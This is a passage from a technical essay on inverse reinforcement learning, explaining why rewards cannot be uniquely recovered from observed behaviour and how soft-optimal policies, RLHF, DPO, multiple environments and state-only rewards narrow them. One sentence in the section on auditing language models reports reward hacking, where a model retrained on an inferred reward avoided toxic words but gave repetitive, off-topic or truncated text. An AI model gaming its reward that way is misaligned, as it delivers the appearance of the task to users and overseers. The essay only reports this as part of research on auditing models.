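But the condition requires only that each non-optimal action has a negative advantage, so the observer can rescale each of these advantages separately. Here the analogy with the mechanical multiplier fails. The two-state example hides the difference because each state has only one wrong action. In the three-state example with rewards 0, 0.9 and 1, going to A instead of C has an advantage of −0.9, and going to B has an advantage of −0.09. A common factor c(s) preserves their order within each state, and if the factor is also the same in every state, an agent that can no longer reach C still goes to B. Multiplying A's advantage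 by 0.1 and B's by 10 in every state reverses the order. The agent's policy is unchanged while C is open, but the agent goes to A when C closes.

A particle moving in one coordinate has nothing comparable, because its departure from the law of motion is the single number ẍ − F. In several coordinates, the Helmholtz conditions relate the entries of the multiplier matrix to one another, whereas no such conditions apply to a table of rewards. Casti's remainder D for nonlinear controllers is a closer match, since it is zero at the optimal control but can otherwise vary with the control.

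Other researchers have published the same decomposition explicitly. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits it to Metelli and colleagues (2021) and gives a version for tasks with a fixed number of steps. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) also interprets the free term as an advantage, and notes that its size cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) when rewards must lie between 0 and 1. This limit is 10 in the two-state example.

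The formula also shows that if the agent has one best action in each state, observing its entire policy does not reduce the number of unknowns. With n states and m actions, there are nm unknown rewards. The observer can still choose n state values freely and n(m − 1) advantages subject only to their sign, which again makes nm numbers. The gains of a linear controller gave equations for its cost only because the observer had assumed that the cost was quadratic. An agent that randomises reveals more, because the frequency of each inferior action depends on how large its advantage is.

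Allowing the reward to depend on the next state as well, as Skalse and colleagues do, adds another ambiguity. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes. A reward of 2 for the first and 0 for the second has the same average as a reward of 1 for each, so an agent that maximises its expected reward behaves identically in both cases.

The theorem about observed policies assumes that an agent with several equally good actions takes each of them some of the time. If it always takes the same one, an unchosen action may have zero advantage, and a constant reward again fits the behaviour. Under this assumption, the reward changes that the observed policy cannot rule out are exactly those that don't affect which policies are optimal in the same environment.

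Trajectories give less information than a policy, since an optimal agent may never visit some states. Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards in those states are almost unconstrained, although the rewards for leaving the visited states may have to offset them. For example, an agent that starts in B and stays there, earning 1 per step, could have a reward of 100 per step for staying in A. Being in A would then be worth 1,000, so the reward for moving from B to A would have to be −890 or less for staying in B to be optimal.

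## An agent that randomises, with language models as an example

Some agents occasionally take worse actions, and take the worst ones least often. If the observer knows exactly how such an agent's choices depend on value, the frequencies of those choices determine the advantage of every action in every state, leaving only a function of the state undetermined.

### Soft-optimal choice

The usual model of such an agent gives it a bonus for being unpredictable. The agent maximises the expected sum of

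γᵗ[f(sₜ, aₜ) − λ log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

where f is the reward function and π the policy. The quantity −log π(a|s) is large for rare actions. Its average over the agent's choices in a state is the entropy, which is highest when the agent takes all actions equally often. The temperature λ sets how much entropy is worth relative to reward.

Write V(s) for the highest value attainable from state s, including the bonus, and Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] for the value of starting with action a. In each state the agent chooses its probabilities to maximise

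Σ π(a|s)[Q(s, a) − λ log π(a|s)]

where the sum runs over the actions. Setting the derivatives to zero, with the constraint that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

π(a|s) = exp{[Q(s, a) − V(s)]/λ}, with V(s) = λ log Σ exp{Q(s, a)/λ}

An agent with this policy is soft-optimal. As λ approaches zero, it takes the best action almost every time. For any positive λ, every action has some probability, and the odds between two actions in the same state depend only on the difference in their values:

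λ log[π(a|s)/π(b|s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

If b is the best action, the right side is the advantage of a.

The agent in the earlier example can move freely among three states, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1. When it always acted optimally, its behaviour did not show whether it preferred A or B. A soft-optimal agent with λ = 1 goes to C 43% of the time, to B 39% and to A 18%, so its preference for B over A is visible while C is open. If someone closes C, it goes to B 69% of the time.

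This takes longer to observe when the agent is more reliable. In the two-state example with a reward of 1 in B, the wrong action has an advantage of −0.9. The agent takes it 29% of the time at λ = 1, but only about once in 8,100 choices at λ = 0.1.

### All the rewards that fit a soft-optimal policy

Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows the policy, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the temperature, and that every action has a positive probability. They prove that for any function v of the state, the reward

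f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γE[v(s′)] + v(s)

makes π the soft-optimal policy, and that no other reward does.

The second claim is the easier one. Taking logarithms in the formula for a soft-optimal policy gives

λ log π(a|s) = f(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)

Solving for f gives the formula in the theorem, with v equal to the agent's value function V. Any reward that produces π must therefore have this form.

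For the first claim, choose any v, define f by the formula, and let V be the value function that f produces. Writing g = (V − v)/λ and substituting f into the equation for V gives

exp g(s) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γE[g(s′)])

The right side is an average of terms no larger than exp(γ max g). In the state where g is largest, this means max g ≤ γ max g, and since γ is below 1, max g cannot be positive. The same argument in the state where g is smallest shows that min g cannot be negative. So g is zero everywhere, V equals v, and the soft-optimal policy for f is the observed one.

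Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy gives n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns, one value v(s) for each state, whereas all nk rewards were free for the always-optimal agent.

Any two rewards that fit the policy differ by potential shaping, averaged over the next state. In mechanical terms, the observer can still add a total derivative but can no longer change the multiplier. A constant v adds the same amount to every reward, which does not affect an agent that acts forever. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, points out that such a shift is harmless only if the agent's choices cannot change how long the task lasts. A traveller stops at the destination, so adding a constant to the reward for every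 stretch of road favours routes with more stretches if the constant is positive and routes with fewer if it is negative.

The theorem also implies that every policy that gives each action a positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward. Observing a policy in one environment therefore cannot confirm that the agent is soft-optimal. If an agent always intends the best action but takes another by mistake 20% of the time, the formula still gives a reward, although the mistakes contain no information about the advantages.

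### The two-state agent at 80%

Suppose that λ = 1 and that the two-state agent takes the better action, switching in A and staying in B, 80% of the time. The logarithms of 0.8 and 0.2 are −0.22 and −1.61. Two choices of v give these rewards:

| Choice of v | Switch in A | Stay in A | Stay in B | Switch in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 in both states | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| v(A) = 0, v(B) = 10 | −9.22 | −1.61 | 0.78 | 8.39 |

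With v(B) = 10, the immediate reward favours the wrong action by 7.61 in both states. But reaching B is worth 10 more than reaching A, or 9 after discounting, so the better action is ahead by 1.39 overall. This is the logarithm of 4, which matches the observed odds of 4 to 1. The policy depends on the sum of immediate reward and future value, so the observer cannot tell how much each contributes.

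A known deadline can distinguish these rewards. On the last step, the agent's choice depends only on the immediate reward and any known final reward. If there is no final reward, an agent with the rewards in the first row takes the better action 80% of the time through the last step, while an agent with the rewards in the second row takes it about once in 2,000 choices on that step. Cao and colleagues prove that the time-dependent policy determines, up to a constant, a reward that stays the same over time if the agent can reach every state and different sequences of actions lead to sufficiently varied patterns of visits. Their result extends earlier work by Kim and colleagues on environments without chance.

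### Fixing the free function

Economists knew about this ambiguity long before 2021. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the agent always takes the action with the highest total value, but the reward for each action includes a random shock that the agent sees and the observer does not. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard model for the largest of many random quantities, the choice probabilities have the same exponential form as those of a soft-optimal agent. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two models are equivalent once their scales match. A record of states and actions therefore cannot show whether an agent randomises or responds to circumstances the observer cannot see.

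Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with proving, for these economic models, that rewards with the same choice probabilities differ only by a function of the state, in the way described by the formula. They also gave the classical remedy, which is to assume that the observer knows the reward for one "anchor" action in each state. In a study of shoppers, for example, an economist might set the reward for buying nothing to zero. The theorem's formula for the anchor action then becomes an equation for v,

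v(s) = γE[v(s′)] − λ log π(anchor|s)

which has exactly one bounded solution. The formula then gives the rewards for all the other actions.

Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, generalise this rule. Their observer fixes a weighted average of the rewards in each state. Putting all the weight on one action gives the anchor rule, and equal weights with an average of zero make the rewards in each state add up to zero. The table applies these rules to the agent that takes the better action 80% of the time, along with a rule that makes the reward depend only on the state:

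| Rule | Switch in A | Stay in A | Stay in B | Switch in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying earns 0 | 13.86 | 0 | 0 | −13.86 |
| Switching earns 0 | 0 | −0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Rewards in each state add up to 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Reward depends only on the state, with 0 in A | 0 | 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 |

Kang calls the anchor rule a normalisation and not a restriction, because it fits any policy. The state-only rule is a restriction because it requires the agent to move to B with the same probability from both states. It would not fit an agent that switched in A 80% of the time and stayed in B 70% of the time. Any of these rules recovers the agent's true rewards only if the rule is true of the agent. An observer who wrongly assumes that staying earns nothing will greatly overestimate how much this agent cares about switching.

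The observer can answer some questions without any such rule. Van der Laan and colleagues show that every fitting reward gives the same difference in expected total reward between two policies, so the observer can use log π(a|s), the reward with v = 0. For the two-state agent, every reward in both tables gives always moving to B or staying there an expected total reward 13.86 higher than always moving to A or staying there. The observer can also predict what the agent will do when an action becomes unavailable, as when C closed in the three-state example. Van der Laan and colleagues derive confidence intervals for quantities of this kind. The fitting rewards give the same results only for the original transition probabilities and discount factor.

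Machine-learning researchers have also tried to learn the division between reward and future value from data. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and colleagues proposed in 2017, a classifier learns to distinguish the agent's moves from an imitator's. Its score has a reward part and a potential-shaping part. Kang shows that if training succeeds perfectly in an environment without chance, the total score equals log π(a|s), which an observer could estimate by counting the agent's choices. The reward part is correct, up to a constant, only if the true reward also depends on the state alone and the possible transitions connect the states well enough.

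Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the theorem to continuous states and actions over a fixed number of steps. Rewards that fit the behaviour may then differ by shaping and by arbitrary changes in situations that the agent reaches with probability zero. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights falls roughly in proportion to 1/N for N demonstrations. This error excludes combinations of weights that amount to shaping, because no number of demonstrations reveals them. They also prove that searching for the best reward of the form λ log π(a|s) is equivalent to fitting the policy directly by maximum likelihood, so an observer who does this imitates the agent but learns nothing further about its objective.

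Games add a further ambiguity. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers a follower who responds with soft-optimal probabilities to a leader who randomises. An observer can infer the average reward for each response, up to a constant, from the follower's choices, but not how that reward depends on the leader's action. If the leader takes two actions equally often, a response that earns 2 against one and 0 against the other looks the same as a response that always earns 1. The paper therefore aims for a reward that predicts the follower's responses but may differ from the true one.

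### The temperature

All of these results assume that the observer knows λ. For the agent at 80%, the advantage of the wrong action is

λ log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39λ

If the temperature λ is 1, the advantage is −1.39. If λ is 10, the advantage is −13.86, and an agent with this temperature and rewards ten times as large behaves exactly like the first. An unknown but constant temperature therefore leaves one positive factor, common to all rewards, undetermined. Van der Laan and colleagues set the temperature to 1 and express rewards in the resulting units. Advantages in these units can be compared across states, but not converted into money or any other outside unit.

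The temperature may also vary from state to state, for instance if a driver pays less attention on a familiar road. The derivation goes through as before, with λ(s) in place of λ:

f(s, a) = λ(s) log π(a|s) − γE[v(s′)] + v(s)

If the observer doesn't know λ(s), then λ(s) has the same effect as the factor c(s), which rescaled the advantages of an always-optimal agent independently in each state. The observer can still recover the ratios between advantages in a state, because they all share the same factor. In the three-state example, going to A is ten times as bad as going to B, relative to C, whatever the value of λ(s).

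A bonus of known size would reveal the temperature. Suppose the two-state agent is offered a single bonus of 1.39 for staying in A on its next move. The probability of staying rises from 20% to 50% if λ(A) is 1, but only to 22% if λ(A) is 10.

### Language models trained on preferences

A language model turns a prompt x into an answer y by drawing tokens (words or parts of words) at random, one at a time, so it is an agent that randomises. Anyone with full access to the model can calculate its policy π(y|x) instead of estimating it from samples.

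In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use people's judgements to train a reward model r(x, y), then adjust the language model to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

The reference model π_ref is the language model before this training. The second term penalises the new model for moving away from it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the whole answer counts as one action, there is no next state, and this is the problem of a soft-optimal agent with temperature β and reward r + β log π_ref. The theorem then gives

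r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + v(x)

So the two models together determine the reward up to a function of the prompt, v(x). For the reward used in training, v(x) = β log Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp[r(x, y)/β] over all answers y. An observer cannot calculate Z(x) without knowing r.

The inferred reward depends on the reference model as much as on the trained one. Suppose that the model gave one answer 90% of the time and another 10% before training, and gives each half the time after training. The formula gives the originally rarer answer a reward higher by β log 9, or about 2.2β, even though the new behaviour alone would suggest that the model is indifferent between the two.

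Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this relation to skip the separate reward model. It starts from the Bradley–Terry model of human judgement, in which a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z})

Replacing r with the formula for r gives

σ(β log[π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)])

The unknown v(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Developers can then adjust π directly to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) sets out these steps and credits the method to Rafailov and colleagues (2023).

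*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) proves that adding a function of the prompt to the reward changes neither the preference probabilities nor the optimal policy. The result for preferences also covers rankings of more than two answers. Training a model to answer prompts therefore doesn't require knowing this function.

The relation between reward and policy is exact only if the model can assign any probability to any answer. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out that a model with too few adjustable parameters to do this can express only some rewards. The reward behind people's judgements may not be among them, even after allowing for v(x).

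### What comparisons of answers leave open

If people prefer y₁ to y₂ 80% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives a reward difference of 1.39. The rewards could be 5 and 3.61, or −5 and −6.39. Such comparisons identify the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, but not whether either answer is good, or whether a model did better on one prompt than on another. Because the baseline for each prompt is arbitrary, a developer can't use the recovered reward to tell which prompts need a human expert. *A-IPO* (2025), which adds the user's inferred intention to the model, sets the baseline for each prompt to β log Z by choice. The guarantees in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) also allow the true reward to differ by a shift for each prompt.

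The difference of 1.39 also depends on the assumption that people's judgements are equally noisy everywhere. If they take less care over some prompts, the scale of the recovered reward varies with the prompt, just as an unknown λ(s) rescales advantages. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) allows both the attention and the default preference to vary from pair to pair. The log-odds of preferring y₁ are then

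attention × (difference in reward) + default

where the default is a habit such as choosing the longer answer. An 80% preference fits full attention, a reward difference of 1.39 and no default. It also fits an attention of 0.5, a reward difference of −1 and a default of 1.89, so the less popular answer may be the one that people would choose on reflection. The paper proves that some set of defaults makes any reward fit any comparison data. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind, or training a larger reward model, therefore cannot solve the problem.

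When each token is a separate action, later rewards matter again, and an observer can assign any value to each partial answer. The observer can therefore move reward from one token to another without changing what the model writes. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that resolves this by taking a model's logits, the scores it converts into probabilities, as the action values Q. The reward for a token is then its logit minus the value V of the text that results. The method's justification assumes that the training text came from near-optimal experts. However, the recovered reward for a single token still depends partly on an offset that doesn't affect the model's output, because adding a constant to every logit at one point in the text leaves the probabilities there unchanged but raises the reward for the next token and lowers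 the reward for the previous one by the same amount.

Setting v = 0 gives a simpler reward, the log-probability of each token. This reward reproduces the model only if the agent that maximises it also receives the matching entropy bonus. Without the bonus, the two-state agent would take the better action every time instead of 80% of the time, and a language model would favour the most predictable text. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) calls this a triviality bias. Its method counters this bias by comparing a specialist model with a generalist one, much as DPO compares a trained model with its reference, and adding a correction that depends on the token's probability.

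### Inferring rewards from language models' outputs

Several experiments have tried to recover the reward behind a trained language model from the text it produces. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, so they had a known objective to compare with their results. They then looked for a weighted sum of the model's internal features that scored non-toxic outputs from the trained model above toxic outputs from the original one. When the toxic text scored higher, the fitting procedure counted the gap between the two scores double.

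The inferred rewards separated toxic from non-toxic text with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, on test sentences of which half were toxic. The researchers also retrained the original models with the inferred rewards. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% when the classifier supplied the reward. The larger model is a weak test, because even the classifier's reward had reduced toxicity only from 23.7% to 22.2%.

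More than one reward achieved high accuracy. The fitting ran for 60 rounds and produced a candidate reward after each. Eight candidates performed about equally well but differed in the size of their rewards. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength that reflects the range of human preferences, and suggest that users pick the candidate that suits their needs. But all eight came from the same fitting run on a model trained with a single classifier, so their differences are not evidence about differences between people.

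Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, measured non-uniqueness in seven language models of 70 million to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, they took one continuation of about 20 tokens from the model before toxicity training and one from the model afterwards. They assumed that the trained model's continuation was preferred, with preference probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model.

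There is a good reason for this assumption, even though nobody compared the two texts. Suppose that an observer has one answer from each model but doesn't know which is which. If RLHF reached its optimum, the formula for r implies that y₁ came from the trained model with probability

σ([r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]/β)

Learning to tell the models apart is therefore equivalent to learning the reward, up to the factor β and a function of the prompt. An auditor who could calculate both models' probabilities could compute it directly from the ratio π/π_ref, without learning it from samples.

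Bou and colleagues again made the reward a weighted sum of fixed text features. They estimated a probability distribution over the weights, rather than a single set, and updated it in five rounds as they added data. They measured the remaining ambiguity by the log-determinant of the distribution's covariance matrix, which falls as the distribution narrows. For Llama-3.2-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, the log-determinant was −196 with a single round and −897 with sequential updates, although accuracy was similar.

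The model represents text with 2,048 numbers, so this drop of 701 means that the variance of each weight fell by only about 29% on average. The method treats the weights as independent, which can hide the ambiguity it is meant to measure. If two features always rise and fall together, the data determine only the sum of their weights. An approximation with independent weights nevertheless gives each weight a very small variance, even though the difference between them is as uncertain as before.

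Bou and colleagues removed other sources of ambiguity by assumption. They fixed the temperature, which sets the reward's scale, and let the reward depend only on the continuation, which rules out a separate baseline for each prompt. They acknowledge that a linear reward is restrictive and that the results depend on the quality of the features.

Retraining the original model with the inferred reward was a more demanding test. The reward from the first round led to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in an unintended way. The retrained model's outputs avoided toxic words but were repetitive, off topic or cut short. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. The uncertainty estimates were also useful because they rose with a text's distance from the training data (correlation 0.989). On a second task, where the true reward measured helpfulness,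 the method predicted the preferred answer only about 73% of the time for both the 1-billion-parameter and the 8-billion-parameter model.

*Learning from Failures* (2025) tries to narrow the set of candidate rewards by giving extra weight to difficult pairs, where the inferred reward is uncertain or disagrees with known correct labels. These pairs can rule out rewards that easy pairs allow. However, the labels do not come from the model's behaviour, and an auditor examining a model with an unknown objective would not have them.

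## The same agent in several environments

The soft-optimal two-state agent described earlier, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, chooses B 80% of the time in either state, by switching in A or staying in B. Let Δ = v(B) − v(A), which is how much more being in B is worth than being in A. The observer can choose any Δ, and the two rewards compared earlier have Δ = 0 and Δ = 10.

If a fault makes "switch" in A lead back to A, both actions have the same future, so only the immediate rewards affect the choice. An agent with Δ = 0 still chooses "switch" 80% of the time, while an agent with Δ = 10, whose immediate reward favours staying, chooses it about 0.05% of the time. The observer could not have predicted which behaviour to expect, however much data they had collected from the original environment.

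This is the problem behind Lucas's critique of economic forecasting. Cao and colleagues quote his argument that a change in regulation "will systematically alter the structure of econometric models" because people adapt their decision rules.

Economists who follow Lucas estimate preferences first and then compute behaviour under new conditions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been among the world's highest and has varied little. Past data therefore don't show directly what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated Danish drivers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax. They then calculated that a lower car tax and a higher petrol tax would benefit most citizens, raise revenue and reduce carbon emissions. Rawat and Rust warn that such predictions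 can fail if the assumption used to select one reward is wrong, even if the model fits past choices perfectly.

### How a second policy determines the reward

Suppose that two soft-optimal agents have the same reward function but different discount factors, or face different transition probabilities. The observer knows both policies and both environments. The formula for the rewards that fit a policy applies to each agent, so

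λ log π(a|s) − γE[v(s′)] + v(s) = λ log π̃(a|s) − γ̃Ẽ[ṽ(s′)] + ṽ(s)

where the tildes mark the second agent. Both sides equal the shared reward f(s, a). With n states and k actions, this gives nk linear equations for the 2n unknown values of v and ṽ.

Cao and colleagues prove that the solution determines f up to an added constant if the two problems are "value-distinguishing". This means that the equation

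w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

can hold for all states and actions only if w or w̃ is constant. Without this condition, the observer could add w to v and w̃ to ṽ and obtain a different reward that also fits both policies. The theorem also allows for the possibility that no common reward exists.

For the two-state agent, one extra number is enough. Its log-odds of heading for B are log 4 = 1.39, made up of an immediate part, 1.39 − 0.9Δ, and a future part, 0.9Δ. Let a less patient agent with γ = 0.5 act in the same environment. Starting in B instead of A adds Δ to the immediate reward whichever state the agent heads for, so the difference in value is Δ at any discount factor. The less patient agent's log-odds are therefore

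1.39 − 0.9Δ + 0.5Δ = 1.39 − 0.4Δ

and the observer can solve for Δ. The faulty switch would serve equally well as a second environment:

| Δ | Heads for B when γ = 0.5 | Chooses "switch" in A when it leads back to A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1.54 | 68% | 50% |
| 10 | 7% | 0.05% |

The second policy also lets us test whether the agents share a reward. Every reward that fits the original policy implies that the less patient agent heads for B equally often from A and from B. If it did so 60% of the time from A and 70% from B, no single reward would fit both policies.

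The precision of the answer depends on how different the two problems are. To find Δ, the observer divides a difference in log-odds by the difference in discount factors. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, an error of 0.05 in the log-odds becomes an error of 5 in Δ. Cao and colleagues likewise note that the general equations have a stable solution only if they are well conditioned. In a simulation with 10 states, 5 actions and widely separated discount factors of 0.95 and 0.25, they recovered the true reward up to a constant, with small numerical errors. When they fitted only one of the two policies, they reproduced it closely but got the wrong reward.

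Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the value-distinguishing condition into a test that a computer can run. For each action, they place the matrices I − γP_a and I − γ̃P̃_a side by side, then stack the results. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1. In 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35. The test extends to any number of agents.

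It also shows that observing the agent under two discount factors is not always enough when the environment stays the same. Two are enough if and only if, for every non-constant function of the state, the agent's choice of action affects the function's expected next value in at least one state. They are enough in the linear-quadratic problem that Cao and colleagues studied.

### What the agent cannot influence

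A farmer may enjoy sunny days but cannot affect how many there are, so adding 5 to the reward for each sunny day leaves every choice unchanged. Rolland and colleagues prove that if some part of the state evolves independently of everything else, as the weather does here, observing any number of experts is not enough to identify the reward. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme case in which the next state is completely random whatever the agent does, so adding 10 to the reward in one state does not change behaviour.

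This ambiguity is harmless as long as the farmer cannot control the weather, but it would matter if the farmer were choosing which country to move to.

Rolland and colleagues therefore define a weaker requirement than identifying the reward. Observed environments generalise to a new one if every reward that fits the observed experts leads to optimal behaviour there. This holds if and only if watching an expert in the new environment would reveal nothing further about the reward. An engineer who knows the new environment's transition probabilities can test this condition with another comparison of matrix ranks before using the reward there.

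Rolland and colleagues tried this on a grid where wind pushes the agent an extra step. The state includes the wind direction, which the agent can't affect, so the reward is never identifiable. Observing experts under different wind patterns still narrowed the set of candidate rewards, though a fifth expert narrowed it no further. An agent trained on the recovered reward behaved optimally under a new wind pattern. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number of experts needed depends on the number of wind directions.

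Their other example is a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. Two simulated firms, with volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04, gave a matrix of rank 552, far short of the 799 needed for identification. The observer could still predict the behaviour of a firm with a volatility of 0.6. These results assume that the firms share a reward and that the observer knows how productivity evolves in each case.

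### Environments chosen by the experimenter

An agent that always takes the best action reveals less in each environment, because each choice shows which option is better but not by how much. An experimenter who controls the environment can make up for this by choosing the environments well. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a procedure for doing this when rewards depend only on the state and the experimenter can set every transition probability.

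The procedure begins by finding the best and worst states. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent choose which state in each pair to stay in. One environment can contain all the pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same method finds the worst state.

In each remaining state, the experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying there forever and entering a lottery, which moves it permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The earlier agent, with rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1 in A, B and C, accepts the lottery in B only if α is below 0.1, so B's reward lies nine tenths of the way from A's to C's. The experimenter approximates this threshold by repeatedly halving the range of possible α, for all states at once.

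For d states and a precision of ε, the number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε). With 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01, it takes ten experiments to find the best state, ten to find the worst and seven to estimate the rewards of all the others. The recovered reward is unique up to scale and an added constant, provided the true reward is not constant.

Few experimenters have this much control. For those who have only a limited set of environments, the paper recommends choosing at each step the one guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of candidate rewards. If the best strategy can guarantee a certain reduction in volume with n experiments, this greedy method comes within ε of that reduction in at most n ln(V/ε) experiments, where V bounds the initial volume.

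Someone studying a mouse, for example, can move the walls of a maze. If the mouse always goes to square x, it may or may not also value square y. Suppose the experimenter moves the walls so that x is 11 steps away and y is 4, and the mouse goes to y and stays there. If the mouse's discount factor is 0.8 and no other square has a reward, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or 21%, as much as x. In simulated 10 × 10 mazes with a largest reward of 10, the largest error in any square's reward averaged more than 5, even with the best method that used a single maze. Letting participants choose where to land in the arm-reaching experiment served the same purpose as moving the walls, because it forced a trade-off between two costs.

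### Rewards that depend only on the state

Instead of collecting more data, the observer can restrict the reward. If it depends only on the state, the immediate reward is the same for every action, so differences in choice probability must come entirely from the future:

λ log[π(a|s)/π(b|s)] = γ(E[v(s′)|s, a] − E[v(s′)|s, b])

Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward exists if and only if some function v satisfies this equation for every state and every pair of actions. For the agent that heads for B 80% of the time from both states, the equation is log 4 = 0.9Δ in both, so Δ = 1.54, which equals the difference in reward found earlier.

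The test also shows why no state-only reward fits an agent that heads for B 80% of the time from A but 70% from B. Its choices in A require Δ = 1.54, but its choices in B require Δ = log(7/3)/0.9 = 0.94.

This test is the counterpart of the Helmholtz conditions. Without the restriction, a reward always exists and n values remain free, just as a law of motion in one coordinate always has many Lagrangians. The restriction imposes n(k − 1) equations on those n values, so for some policies no reward satisfies it. When such a reward exists, it is usually unique up to a constant.

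A policy estimated from data, unlike an exact law of motion, never satisfies such equations exactly. With 100 visits to each state, the difference between observed frequencies of 80% and 70% has a standard error of 6 percentage points, too large to rule out a state-only reward. With 1,000 visits, the standard error falls to about 2 points. If the equations have no exact solution, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing v by least squares, which makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible by that measure.

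Passing the test does not prove that the reward depends only on the state. The policy with 80% in both states passes, but it also fits Δ = 0 and Δ = 10. Observing the agent with the faulty switch would show whether its reward is state-only. If it is, the agent would have no reason to prefer either action when both lead back to A, so it would choose each half the time.

Rolland and colleagues point out that a state-only reward is unique up to a constant under exactly the same condition that makes two discount factors sufficient to identify the reward. So if observing a second, less patient agent is not enough to identify the reward in an environment, assuming a state-only reward is not enough either.

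For example, a commuter might spend every night at home and every day at one of several offices. Adding any amount c to the reward for every office and subtracting c/γ from the reward for home changes the total discounted reward by an amount that depends only on where the commuter starts. The commuter's choices among offices therefore reveal which office they prefer, but not whether they like work better than home.

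For deterministic environments, Cao and colleagues state this as a rule about links between states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach each of them in one step from the same state. The state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if chains of links connect all the states. The offices are linked to one another, but home is not linked to any of them.

The restriction can help a reward transfer to a new body as well as a new place. Rawat and Rust recount an experiment in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A policy learned by imitation then failed completely, but a reward learned by the adversarial method described earlier allowed the robot to develop a new crawling gait. That method's guarantee depends on the same restriction.

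Other kinds of restrictions can make it possible to identify the reward when no number of experts would be enough. For the simulated firm, Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of its output, its existing capital and its investment. Data from two experts were then enough to determine all three weights exactly, even though the firm could not control its productivity. The true reward in this simulation did have the assumed form, but an economist studying a real firm could not be sure of this.

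### A deadline as a series of environments

A known deadline can serve the same purpose as a change of environment, because the agent faces a slightly different problem at every step even though its reward stays the same.

Kim and colleagues worked out when a deadline makes the reward of a soft-optimal agent identifiable in a deterministic environment. In such an environment, the probability of each trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward (at λ = 1), so the observer can calculate the difference in total reward between any two trajectories from the same starting state. Recovering the reward for each state and action from these differences requires sufficiently varied trajectories.

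The condition uses a graph with one point for each state-action pair and an arrow from each pair to every pair that can follow it. When every point can be reached from every other, the reward is identifiable up to a constant, for a long enough deadline, if and only if the graph is aperiodic. This means that no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle. A deadline of 2T₀ is long enough if the agent could be at any point after exactly T₀ steps.

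The commuter's reward is not identifiable because every cycle in the graph has an even length. All trajectories of a given length that start at home contain the same number of nights at home and the same number of days at work, so comparing them cannot show how the commuter values one against the other. If the commuter could also stay at home during the day, the graph would contain a cycle of length 1, and the reward would be identifiable. Kim and colleagues therefore advise a neuroscientist who studies mice in a maze to let the mice stay still.

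Two decisions are enough for the two-state agent if it starts in A and the observer knows the final reward. The observer can then compare the agent's first and last choices in A to work out how much more B is worth than A with one step left.

### Choosing among the rewards that remain

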